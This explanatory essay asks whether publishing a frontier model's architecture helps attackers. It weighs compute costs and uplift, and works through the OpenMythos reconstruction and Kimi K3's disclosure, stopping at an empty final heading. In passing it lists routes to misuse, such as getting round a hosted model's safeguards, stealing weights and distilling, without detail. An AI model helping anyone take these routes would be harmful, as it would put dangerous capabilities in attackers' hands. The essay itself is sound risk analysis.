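# Does publishing the architecture of a frontier AI model help attackers?

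## What an architecture design contains and what an attacker would still need

The architecture of an AI model is the design of its neural network, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) used to publish this design along with much else about their work. OpenAI released details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost no such details when it introduced GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute developers' growing reluctance to publish to concerns about competitive advantage and potential misuse in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

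The misuse worry is about dangerous-capability models, which can give serious help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or comparable harm. An architecture by itself gives no such help, because someone must first train a model from it, and training is the expensive part. How much a published design helps an attacker therefore depends on what they would still need after reading it and how much of it they could have found elsewhere.

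### What goes into a frontier model

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, the model makes a guess, for example at the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights contain everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model.

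Most frontier models are transformers, a family of architectures built around "attention", a mechanism that determines which parts of the input matter most for the part being processed. Designers still have many choices to make within that family, such as the number of layers, their width and the variant of attention. Many also use a mixture of experts, which runs only a few of the model's many sub-networks for each piece of text, so that a very large model needs less computation to run.

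Most of the work of developing a model remains after the architecture is settled. Developers still have to collect, clean and filter the training data, and work out a training recipe, which covers the data mixture, schedules, settings and order of stages. The main training run then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Cheaper post-training stages follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

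Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Even so, the run that produces the released model is the smaller part of the compute bill. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share of research and development compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. But most of this other spending buys knowledge of what works, some of which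 ends up in the architecture.

Integration knowledge is the engineering know-how that makes a design train stably and fast on thousands of chips, and much of it is unwritten. Pilz and colleagues warn that a large stock of chips does not guarantee a powerful model, because spreading a training run over an ever larger cluster creates bottlenecks that leave chips idle. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, use "algorithmic insight" to mean any technique or know-how that materially improves AI systems, including architecture. According to the report, these insights range from ideas that fit into a few sentences of conversation to training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

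A typical architecture disclosure describes the model's layers and lists their sizes, sometimes with fragments of the training recipe. It leaves out the data, the weights and nearly all of the integration knowledge, and it supplies no chips. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights active at each step multiplied by the number of steps, a relation that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses for its estimates. Anyone who knows the sizes and the length of training can therefore work out roughly how much compute the developer used, but an attacker would still have to pay for that much compute.

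### How to measure what a publication adds

Uplift is what an attacker can do with a publication beyond what they could have done without it. It is a difference between two situations, only one of which ever happens:

uplift = what the attacker can do with the publication − what the attacker could do without it

Developers already apply the idea to finished models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for weapons risks, which includes the phrase "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well a group of people with access to a model performs against a group without it.

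How much publishing an architecture helps attackers depends mostly on what they could already do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers with little or no AI as its baseline, which makes sense for estimating what AI as a whole adds to a risk. That baseline would be far too low for a newly published architecture, because attackers can already read earlier designs and download trained models. If a group could build nothing dangerous before the publication and still cannot afterwards, the uplift is zero, however dangerous the original model is. Any uplift lasts at most until another developer finds the same technique, which may take weeks or years.

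Where a technique saves compute, its value has a natural unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for post-training techniques. Their procedure looks for a smaller model that uses the technique and beats a larger model that does not, and reads the gain off the difference in training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extend the definition: if the old method needs *C* operations and the new one matches it with *C/f(C)*, the gain is *f(C)*. They write it as a function because the gain can differ between small runs and large ones. At any given size of run,

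effective compute = compute × gain

The practical effect of a more efficient design depends on how much compute its user has. Suppose a new design has a gain of 3, meaning it produces a model as good as the old method would with three times the compute. A group with 10²³ FLOP of compute gets the equivalent of 3 × 10²³, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the same design is still 5,000 times larger. A company with 10²⁶ FLOP gets the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁶, which may be enough to match a model that the leaders trained the year before.

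Gundlach and colleagues' definition covers the training recipe as well as the architecture, so a reader who has only the architecture gets only part of a published gain measured for both.

A better method lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect. Large developers therefore stay ahead, but an attacker only needs a model good enough to be useful for the attack. Whether the leaders' advantage still protects anyone then depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues think stronger models could find software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them with weaker ones, but they suspect that biotechnology greatly favours the attacker.

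### Four kinds of actor

Pilz and colleagues sort developers by compute alone. When judging misuse, it also helps to separate states from companies, because states can steal on a scale that companies cannot.

| Actor | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or small criminal group | A few rented chips, downloadable models, accounts on hosted services | Compute for any large run, a team of engineers |
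| Well-funded group, such as a crime syndicate | Millions of dollars, some hired specialists | Frontier-scale compute, integration knowledge |
| Follower developer | Substantial compute, experienced engineers, a working training pipeline | The leaders' unpublished methods, part of their compute |
| State | Money, intelligence services, power over companies on its soil | In some cases the newest chips or the engineers to use them |

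In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that he could train a model from scratch that beat GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests for about $73, using eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for three hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's original run had cost about $43,000. Many improvements in methods and hardware together produced this 600-fold fall over seven years, so it can't be attributed to any single published design. The resulting model was also only at the level of 2019. By comparison, the five leading developers each had the equivalent of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s in use at the end of 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

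A follower developer is a company with substantial compute that builds on other developers' published or inferred methods. MiniMax and Z.ai are about the right size. Denain and Wu report that they spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on about a year's research and development compute, against OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Such companies are ordinary businesses and may not wish to harm anyone. They belong in the table because they can turn a design into a working model, which others may then misuse. Compute outside the leading laboratories is not scarce in total, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's supply.

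### The routes to a dangerous model

An attacker who wants a model with dangerous capabilities can train a new one, adapt one with public weights, misuse one that a company hosts, or steal a company's private weights. Only training a new model depends much on a published design.

An attacker who adapts an existing model starts from an open-weight one, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The architecture comes with it, since no one can run the weights without knowing the architecture. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a hosted model. The attacker still needs post-training, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training and prompting techniques are cheap enough for small teams or even individuals. A published fine-tuning trick could therefore help a small group more than a published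 architecture.

An attacker who misuses a hosted model needs an account and some skill at getting round the safeguards, but no knowledge of how the model works inside. The company can monitor users and cut them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. An attacker can also use a hosted model for distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation works on closed models too, because it requires only their outputs.

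An attacker who steals the weights does not need to train the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things the thief would still need: the architecture, and compute to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Publishing the architecture would supply the first, but the thief could probably get it anyway. The architecture contains much less information than the weights, more employees know it, an engineer can memorize it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

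A published design can also help someone attack the deployed model itself. This is a separate question from whether outsiders can build a dangerous model of their own.

### The two arguments

People who expect little harm from publishing an architecture argue that it removes the easiest obstacle and leaves the harder ones in place. They say the main ideas are already public, and that compute and data determine who can build a frontier model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede much of this even for stolen secrets, since a training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point about chips in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. Methods keep getting cheaper, he said, but at every stage "the more money you spend, the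 better model you get". This argument assumes that the attackers who matter are short of compute and will stay short of it. It also assumes that dangerous capabilities require a great deal of compute, which may not be true of some specialised models in biology.

The opposing argument applies the same multiplication to someone who already has the compute. Engineering knowledge is scarce, and a better method multiplies what every chip its owner has can do, in this generation of models and later ones. Denain and Wu observe that if most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the result can replicate it for a fraction of the original cost. Amodei, in the same interview, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". His company sells access to closed models and has a commercial interest in guarding its methods, but he does not contradict himself,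 because his worry is that China, which has its own chips, may be stealing the secrets. The argument applies to a criminal group without chips only if a trailing developer uses the design to build a dangerous model and then releases the weights or loses them to a thief.

The argument therefore rests on two premises. The first is that this chain from leader to follower to attacker holds in practice. The second is that the architecture makes up a large share of what the leaders know and others do not, and this premise has less support than it appears to have. Amodei's secrets and RAND's insights include training recipes, data methods and unwritten know-how, and a developer can publish an architecture while keeping all of those secret.

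## OpenMythos: a guessed design with no trained weights

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusually strong hacking skills. It gave access only to selected partners and did not publish the architecture. Within two weeks an outside developer had written OpenMythos, code for what the architecture might be, and put it online for anyone to download. OpenMythos shows how far someone can get with public research without having seen the design of the model they want to copy.

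### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for withholding it from general release. The skills that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities can also help attackers break in. Anthropic therefore set up a programme, Project Glasswing, that offered the model to organisations that maintain important software and limited its use to cybersecurity work.

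*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. It also turned vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulations of attacks with many steps.

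Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, so the design probably has no hacking component that a reader could copy. A better architecture may have contributed to those improvements, but Anthropic has not said how much. The system card describes the training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and synthetic data from other models, and does not describe the architecture.

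Willison quotes Anthropic as saying at the launch that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, with safeguards that block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic released such a model, Fable 5, on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenMythos appeared in the two months between the launch and that release, when hardly anyone outside the partner organisations could use a model of this class.

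### Where the guess came from

Kye Gomez, a software developer, created the OpenMythos repository on 18 April, according to ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects. The project's page describes OpenMythos as unconnected to Anthropic and as a theoretical reconstruction "based solely on publicly available research and speculation".

Gomez hypothesizes that Mythos is a looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth transformer, which runs some of its layers several times. The rumour fits at least one test result. In *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, Wang (2026) points to GraphWalks, which tests how well a model searches a network of connected points laid out in a very long text. Mythos scored 80% on one version, against 38.7% for Opus 4.6. Looping should help with this kind of step-by-step search, but better training could also raise the score, and Wang calls the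 whole idea speculation.

Gomez is not always so careful. The project's page describes the looped design as "suspected", but says that Mythos "almost certainly" has a mechanism for deciding when to stop looping. A model needs such a mechanism only if it loops, so the second claim cannot be more certain than the first.

### How the proposed design works

In an ordinary transformer, text passes once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer reuses layers. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that running a block of *L* layers *R* times gives the computation of *R* × *L* layers while storing the weights of only *L*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, traces the idea to a 2018 paper on the "Universal Transformer".

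OpenMythos has three parts:

1. The prelude consists of a few ordinary layers that run once. They turn the text into lists of numbers, the encoded input *e*.
2. The recurrent block runs many times. It works on a hidden state *h*, which holds the model's intermediate results, and updates it on every pass.
3. The coda consists of a few more ordinary layers that run once and turn the final state into a prediction of the next token.

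The update on each pass *t* of the recurrent block is

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*·*h*ₜ + *B*·*e* + Transformer(*h*ₜ, *e*)

The first term carries over part of the previous state. The second adds the encoded input again so that the model does not drift away from the original text. The third applies the usual transformer-layer operations, including attention. The model learns the weights *A* and *B* in training.

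Gomez adds a mixture of experts inside the recurrent block. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token, while a few shared experts always run. The hidden state changes between passes, so the router can pick different experts each time. This lets the passes do different work even though they share the same weights. Gomez guesses that Mythos uses about 5% of its weights for each token.

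Looped models are hard to train because the model multiplies the state by *A* on every pass. If *A* were a single number, 1.5, sixteen passes would multiply the starting state by more than 600. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found that in failed training runs, the model had learned values of *A* that make the state grow this way. They rewrote *A* so that each of its values stays between 0 and 1, then tested five learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. The unmodified looped model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, while theirs did so at all five.

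Gomez copied this fix into OpenMythos and thinks Anthropic probably used something similar. University researchers had worked out this piece of integration knowledge on small models and published it a few days before Gomez needed it.

### The claim about 770 million parameters

According to the project's page, a looped model with 770 million parameters (weights) matches the quality of an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion. Gomez infers that Mythos could be much smaller than its abilities suggest. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) repeated the claim three days after the repository appeared but left out its limits.

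The figures come from Prairie and colleagues, who trained looped and ordinary models of four sizes on the same data. Core and Core-Extended are collections of standard tests. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Measure | Ordinary, 770M | Looped, 770M | Ordinary, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core score | 22.42 | 25.07 | 25.45 |
| Core-Extended score | 14.20 | 15.19 | 15.90 |
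| Perplexity on held-out text | 13.08 | 12.49 | 11.95 |
| Perplexity on the Lambada test | 22.37 | 19.71 | 17.26 |

The looped model clearly beats the ordinary model of the same size. It almost matches the larger model on Core, but the larger model is ahead on all four measures. The comparison also doesn't control for compute. The looped model runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it does about 3.3 times as many layer computations per token as the ordinary 770-million-parameter model. The larger model, at 1.3 billion parameters, has only about 1.7 times as many parameters as the ordinary one. The looped model therefore saves memory but probably needs more computation than the larger model.

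Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this trade-off directly. They trained 116 models that loop their middle layers one, two, four or eight times and fitted a formula for how much the repetition helps:

effective parameters = parameters used once + *r*^0.46 × looped parameters

Here *r* is the number of passes. With four passes, the looped parameters are as effective as about 1.9 times as many ordinary ones, but they require four times the computation. In the paper's example, a 410-million-parameter model with four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. At equal training compute, the paper's looped models did worse than ordinary ones.

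Looping performs better in *SMELT* (2026), a study from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that is closer to Gomez's design because it combines looping with a mixture of experts. *SMELT* keeps computation per token, total parameters and the memory needed for long texts almost equal between looped and ordinary models by giving the looped models narrower layers and more experts. The looped models reached the same quality with 6.8% to 18% less training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.07 to 1.22.

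A saving of this size is useful to a large developer but would not let a small group train a frontier model. The saving grew with compute over the range studied, so it may be larger at frontier scale, but the largest models in the study had 54 billion parameters. Two passes also worked better than three or four, while Gomez's configurations allow between 16 and 64.

Looping mainly saves memory, which could help someone run a trained model on cheaper hardware. An attacker who still has to train the model is short of compute, and the measured benefit of looping when compute is limited is small or negative.

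### What the download contains

The OpenMythos package is about 40 kilobytes. It contains code for the architecture and settings for seven model sizes, from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The project also includes a script for training the 3-billion-parameter version on a public collection of educational web pages. Its licence lets anyone use and change the code. One usage example on the project's page calls for a 7-billion-parameter version, which is not among the seven sizes.

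OpenMythos has no trained weights. A model created with its code starts with random numbers as weights and produces random text until someone trains it. Selecting the trillion-parameter setting takes one line of code, but the user would still have to supply everything else a frontier model needs, including the data and compute.

The supplied script trains the 3-billion-parameter version on 30 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the run would need less than 10²² FLOP even if every parameter took part in all 16 passes. Grok 4's training run used at least 50,000 times as much compute.

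Anyone who wants a working looped model can download one with its weights. Raschka describes two such models. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and one version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Both are small, but unlike OpenMythos, they can already write text.

An independent test shows that a model built from the code can at least learn addition. For *Does Giving an AI More 'Thinking Time' Really Make It Smarter?*, a post on a site for software developers, PEPPERCORN trained four copies of a tiny version with 3.4 million parameters to add numbers of two to five digits. Each copy started from a different random point and used four passes through the recurrent block during training. PEPPERCORN then tested them with different numbers of passes. With four, every copy got every sum right. With eight, average accuracy on five-digit sums fell to 86%, and with 32 it fell to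 26%.

This contradicts one of Gomez's main arguments for the design, that a looped model can solve harder problems than it saw in training by running more passes. One tiny model that only does addition would be weak evidence by itself, but Prairie and colleagues found a similar limit in language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, where the benefit of more passes levelled off near the number used in training. Other ways of training a looped model may avoid the problem. These experiments on looped transformers cannot show whether Mythos is one.

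### What OpenMythos can and cannot show about disclosure

OpenMythos is good evidence that a plausible design for a frontier model can come entirely from open literature. Gomez had a first version eleven days after Anthropic's announcement, and its main components had all been described in published papers. Because it has no trained weights, OpenMythos gives an attacker no dangerous capability.

OpenMythos is much weaker evidence about what would happen if Anthropic published the real design, because nobody outside the company knows whether Gomez guessed correctly. Outsiders cannot check the reconstruction against an architecture they have not seen, although Tech Newsday calls it a "falsifiable hypothesis". Running the code does not help, since it would behave the same way whatever is inside Mythos.

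If the guess is right, a small group would gain very little from an official description. A developer trying to catch up could still benefit, because knowing that the design works at frontier scale would let it skip testing the alternatives, and the exact sizes would save it further experiments. If the guess is wrong, the real design may contain a technique that outsiders have not found, and that technique's gain could be much larger or smaller than looping's.

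Another model rumoured to use looping gives reason for caution about how much architecture explains. In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. OpenAI has not confirmed this, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some form of looping, but he attributes most of its improvement to better training recipes and data. His opinion is informed but not based on measurement. If the same is true of Mythos, even a correct copy of its architecture would leave out most of what made the model good at hacking.

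## Kimi K3: a frontier-class design published in full

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that sells its models under the name Kimi, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Eleven days later it released the weights and a 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes the architecture in detail. Anyone who wants to rebuild K3 can therefore work from the official design, whereas Gomez had to guess at Mythos's. They still lack a measure of how much a full description helps.

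K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and its performance was close to the frontier when it was released. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a detailed reading of the technical report, cites K3's score of 57.1 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9. The next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

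### How the design works

K3 is a transformer with 93 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens. In nearly all layers, a mixture of experts then processes each token separately. Moonshot changed both parts and how layers pass on their results.

Ordinary attention takes a lot of memory and computation on long inputs. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the more closely a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the result. The model has to keep all the earlier keys and values in memory, and each new token requires more comparisons than the last. At a million tokens, every layer holds a million entries.

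Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size. The table, *S*, has 128 rows and 128 columns, and each layer has 96 of them working in parallel. When a token with key *k* and value *v* arrives, the model updates the table in two steps:

*S′* = *α* · *S*

*S*ₙₑw = *S′* + *β* · *k* · (*v* − the value *S′* now returns for *k*)

In the first step, *α* holds 128 factors between 0 and 1, one for each row, so old information fades faster in some rows than in others. The second step overwrites what the table held under that key, and *β* sets how much of the old value is replaced. Simpler versions of this idea only added to the table, so values stored under similar keys mixed together.

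A fixed table cannot store every detail of a long text, so K3 uses KDA in only 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use full attention, in a compressed form that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, introduced. Based on the per-token figures in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a million-token input takes about 29 gigabytes of attention memory, compared with about 112 if all 93 layers used compressed full attention.

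Attention Residuals deal with depth. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total and hands the total to the next layer. Every earlier output counts equally in that total, so by layer 90 the contribution of any one early layer is small. Later layers learn to produce larger and larger outputs to have any effect, which can make training unstable. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), which Moonshot's Kimi Team published in March, each layer *l* instead receives a weighted sum:

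input to layer *l* = *a*₀ · (encoded token) + *a*₁ · (output of layer 1) + … + *a*ₗ₋₁ · (output of layer *l* − 1)

The weights *a* add up to 1. Each layer sets them by comparing a learned list of numbers with the earlier outputs, so the weights differ from token to token. Keeping all the outputs available would take too much memory and require too much traffic between chips, so K3 groups its layers into eight blocks and mostly works with one total per block. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that this design adds about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model.

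Each mixture-of-experts layer in K3 has 896 experts. A router picks 16 of them for each token, and two more run for every token. Kimi K2, the previous generation, had 384 and picked eight. The experts are spread across many chips, and the model has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts, so using more experts per token normally means more traffic. K3 uses a method called Stable LatentMoE, which compresses the data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it and expands the combined result afterwards. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that this lets K3 use twice as many experts per token as K2 for the same amount of traffic.

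The "stable" in the name refers to two fixes. The numbers inside the experts tended to grow out of control, so K3 rescales them and caps the experts' intermediate values. The router also tended to send too many tokens to a few experts, which learned more and so received still more tokens, while others learned nothing. DeepSeek corrected this by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed amount after every step. K3 instead uses Quantile Balancing, which calculates the correction directly from the scores in the latest batch.

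Most of these ideas were public before K3. Raschka calls the model a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released in October 2025, and says K3's LatentMoE is essentially the same as the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open model. Chen and colleagues trace Quantile Balancing to a blog post from February 2026. The July report added the exact sizes, the fixes that let the parts work together, and proof that the combination works at 2.8 trillion parameters. The proof may be the most valuable of these to a company about to spend millions on a similar training run.

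### What Moonshot released and what it kept

Moonshot released far more than a typical architecture disclosure contains. *Kimi K3*, an inventory of the release by Diogenes / Oratis, counts six engineering repositories under the permissive MIT and Apache licences, while the weights are under Moonshot's own, more restrictive licence.

| Part of K3 | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layer types, equations and sizes | Some settings |
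| Weights | The full trained model | – |
| Attention code (FlashKDA) | Fast code for reading an input | Fast code for training and for writing output |
| Communication between chips | MoonEP, which spreads expert work evenly | – |
| Post-training | A description, and the AgentENV sandbox software | The reinforcement learning code |
| Data | How Moonshot collected it | The datasets |
| Evaluation | Scores | The in-house tests |

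Some of this is integration knowledge that developers usually keep to themselves, such as how to handle the fading factors in KDA. An H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second on large matrix multiplications but only about 67 trillion on its general-purpose units, so KDA runs fast only if the chip can process 16 tokens together as one matrix. That calculation divides by the accumulated fading factors. In Kimi Linear, a factor could fall almost to zero, and dividing by it could produce a result too large for the chip's number format, so part of the calculation had to use a slower method.

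K3 keeps every factor above *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Over 16 tokens, the result of the division then stays below *e*⁸⁰, which fits in the number format, so the slower route is no longer needed. The fix takes about one line of code and is now public. An engineer who didn't know it could spend weeks looking for the cause of the slowdown.

The gaps matter most to someone who wants to train a model like K3 from scratch. FlashKDA covers only the forward pass, in which the model reads its input. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and Moonshot kept its fast version private. AgentENV runs the isolated virtual machines in which K3 practised tasks during reinforcement learning. Moonshot and its partner kvcache-ai released it under an MIT licence, but it does not include the learning program that used those machines. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes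 that nobody could reproduce the training pipeline without the datasets. The release also does not include a log of failed experiments.

Publishing a model's weights also reveals much of its design, whatever the report contains. For *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), outside researchers opened K3's weight files and found 187 of the learned lists that set how it mixes earlier layers. They could then study how strongly K3 relies on each one.

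### Taking apart the 2.5-fold gain

Moonshot fitted a curve for each model that relates training compute to validation loss, which is the error on text the model has not seen in training. From these curves, it reports that K2 needs about 2.5 times as much compute as K3 to reach the same loss, which it calls an improvement in "overall scaling efficiency". In the technical report's abstract, Moonshot credits this compute-equivalent gain to the new components together with "refined training and data recipes", so the figure does not measure the effect of the architecture alone.

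Moonshot's *Kimi K3* model card, the page most people see when they download the weights, lists the 2.5-fold gain under "New Architecture" and leaves out the recipes. Someone who read only that page would wrongly conclude that copying the design is enough to get the whole gain.

Only one component has a separate figure here. *Attention Residuals* reports that the block version matches the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. If gains multiply, and if this one holds at K3's size, the rest is

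2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2.0

That remaining factor of 2 comes from KDA, LatentMoE, the data and the training recipe combined. The architecture as a whole would then account for a gain between 1.25 and 2.5. Both conditions are uncertain, since two improvements may fix the same weakness and the March experiments used much smaller models than K3. The 1.25 may also need to be lowered to about 1.2 to account for the 4% training overhead.

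Some outside evidence suggests that Attention Residuals help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopted the block version and measured lower loss and better benchmark scores on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. This result supports the direction of Moonshot's claim but does not confirm the figure of 1.25. It also shows that a competent team can reuse a published component within eight months.

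MoonEP's benefit comes on top of the 2.5 gain, because it saves time by keeping all the chips equally busy and does not change how many operations the model needs to reach a given loss. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mistakenly discusses it under the training side's share of the 2.5. Much of what KDA saves is also separate from that gain. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, KDA cut memory use by up to 75% in Kimi Linear and produced output up to six times faster at a million tokens. Anyone who runs the trained model gets those savings with the weights.

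The comparison with K2 also overstates what many developers would gain from copying K3. A developer that already uses some form of linear attention, or has its own solution to the balancing problem, starts from a better baseline than K2.

### What the training run would cost

The rule of thumb used for OpenMythos, six operations per active parameter per token, gives a rough estimate of the compute for K3's main training run. The estimate assumes 30 trillion tokens of text, about the total used to train *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an intermediate model that Moonshot made by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens.

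6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

1.9 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 13 million GPU-hours

13 million × $2 ≈ $26 million

The second line assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, and the third assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about 54 days. The price is proportional to the number of tokens and to the rent, so it would be $13 million with 15 trillion tokens, or $52 million with chips at $4 an hour.

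This figure covers only the one successful run. It leaves out salaries, crashes, earlier experiments and post-training, for which Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of the model and then distilled them into one. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 12% to 23% of research and development compute at Z.ai and MiniMax. If the same range holds for K3, its research and development compute cost between $115 million and $210 million in total.

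A budget of $100,000 buys 50,000 GPU-hours, or 1/260 of K3's training run. The full run would take about 185 years on a machine with eight H100s, like the one Karpathy used to train his GPT-2-level model.

At these prices, the 2.5-fold gain saves far more for a large company than for a small group. A model as good as K3 would need about $65 million of compute with K2's methods, so a company that could use all of K3's improvements would save $39 million. If it copied only Attention Residuals, it would save about $13 million at most. A group with $100,000 and all of the improvements could train a model that would have cost $250,000 with K2's methods, but that model would still be far less capable than K3.

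An actor in between is harder to dismiss. A rich criminal organisation might be able to raise $26 million, and a state certainly could. Compute would then no longer be the main obstacle to a run of this size. Either would still have to hire engineers who can keep ten thousand chips working together, assemble tens of trillions of tokens of good data and cover the cost of its mistakes. Moonshot's report and code make the engineering easier but do little to help with the data. However, such a group can download K3 for free, so it would probably have little reason to train its own model unless it wanted something that K3 and its successors cannot do.

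### The design without the compute

Tim Rots, an independent developer, rebuilt K3 from the technical report. Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026) contains code for the architecture and much of the training and serving systems. Configured at full size, his version has 2.778 trillion parameters, 104.1 billion of them active. Moonshot reports 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion, so he evidently assembled the main parts correctly. He still had to choose values for nine settings that the report's table of model sizes leaves out.

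Counting the parameters of the full model takes no special hardware, because the program never creates them. The version Rots trained has 19.8 million parameters, about 140,000 times fewer than K3. An ordinary computer without a graphics chip can train it.

Rots trained it on 47,902 documents of system documentation and source code. After 3,000 steps, its loss on unseen documents had fallen from 6.27 to 0.84. The share of its output that was valid code, meaning a parser found no grammatical errors, rose from 14% to 70%, compared with 82% for the training documents. A parser checks only grammar, so nonsensical code can pass.

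The result confirms that the published description is good enough to build a model that learns. It is little evidence of whether the design is better than any other, because many small models would learn to write code that parses, and Rots did not report results for a standard transformer of the same size.

Rots also lists what the project lacks. It has no program for training across several machines, and its version of MoonEP plans how to distribute the work but never sends data between chips. Neither its fast KDA code nor Moonshot's includes a backward pass, so the project trains with a slower version. The reinforcement learning code consists of separate functions with no program to run them. Rots describes training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model as out of reach and notes that Moonshot's data and in-house tests are not available.

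Rots had every advantage over Gomez that official disclosure can give. He knew that the design was right, could copy its sizes and could test his code against published equations. His reconstruction was much more faithful, but like Gomez's, it was far too small to be dangerous. For an attacker with his resources, knowing the true design instead of guessing it would have made almost no difference.

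### Using K3 without reading about it

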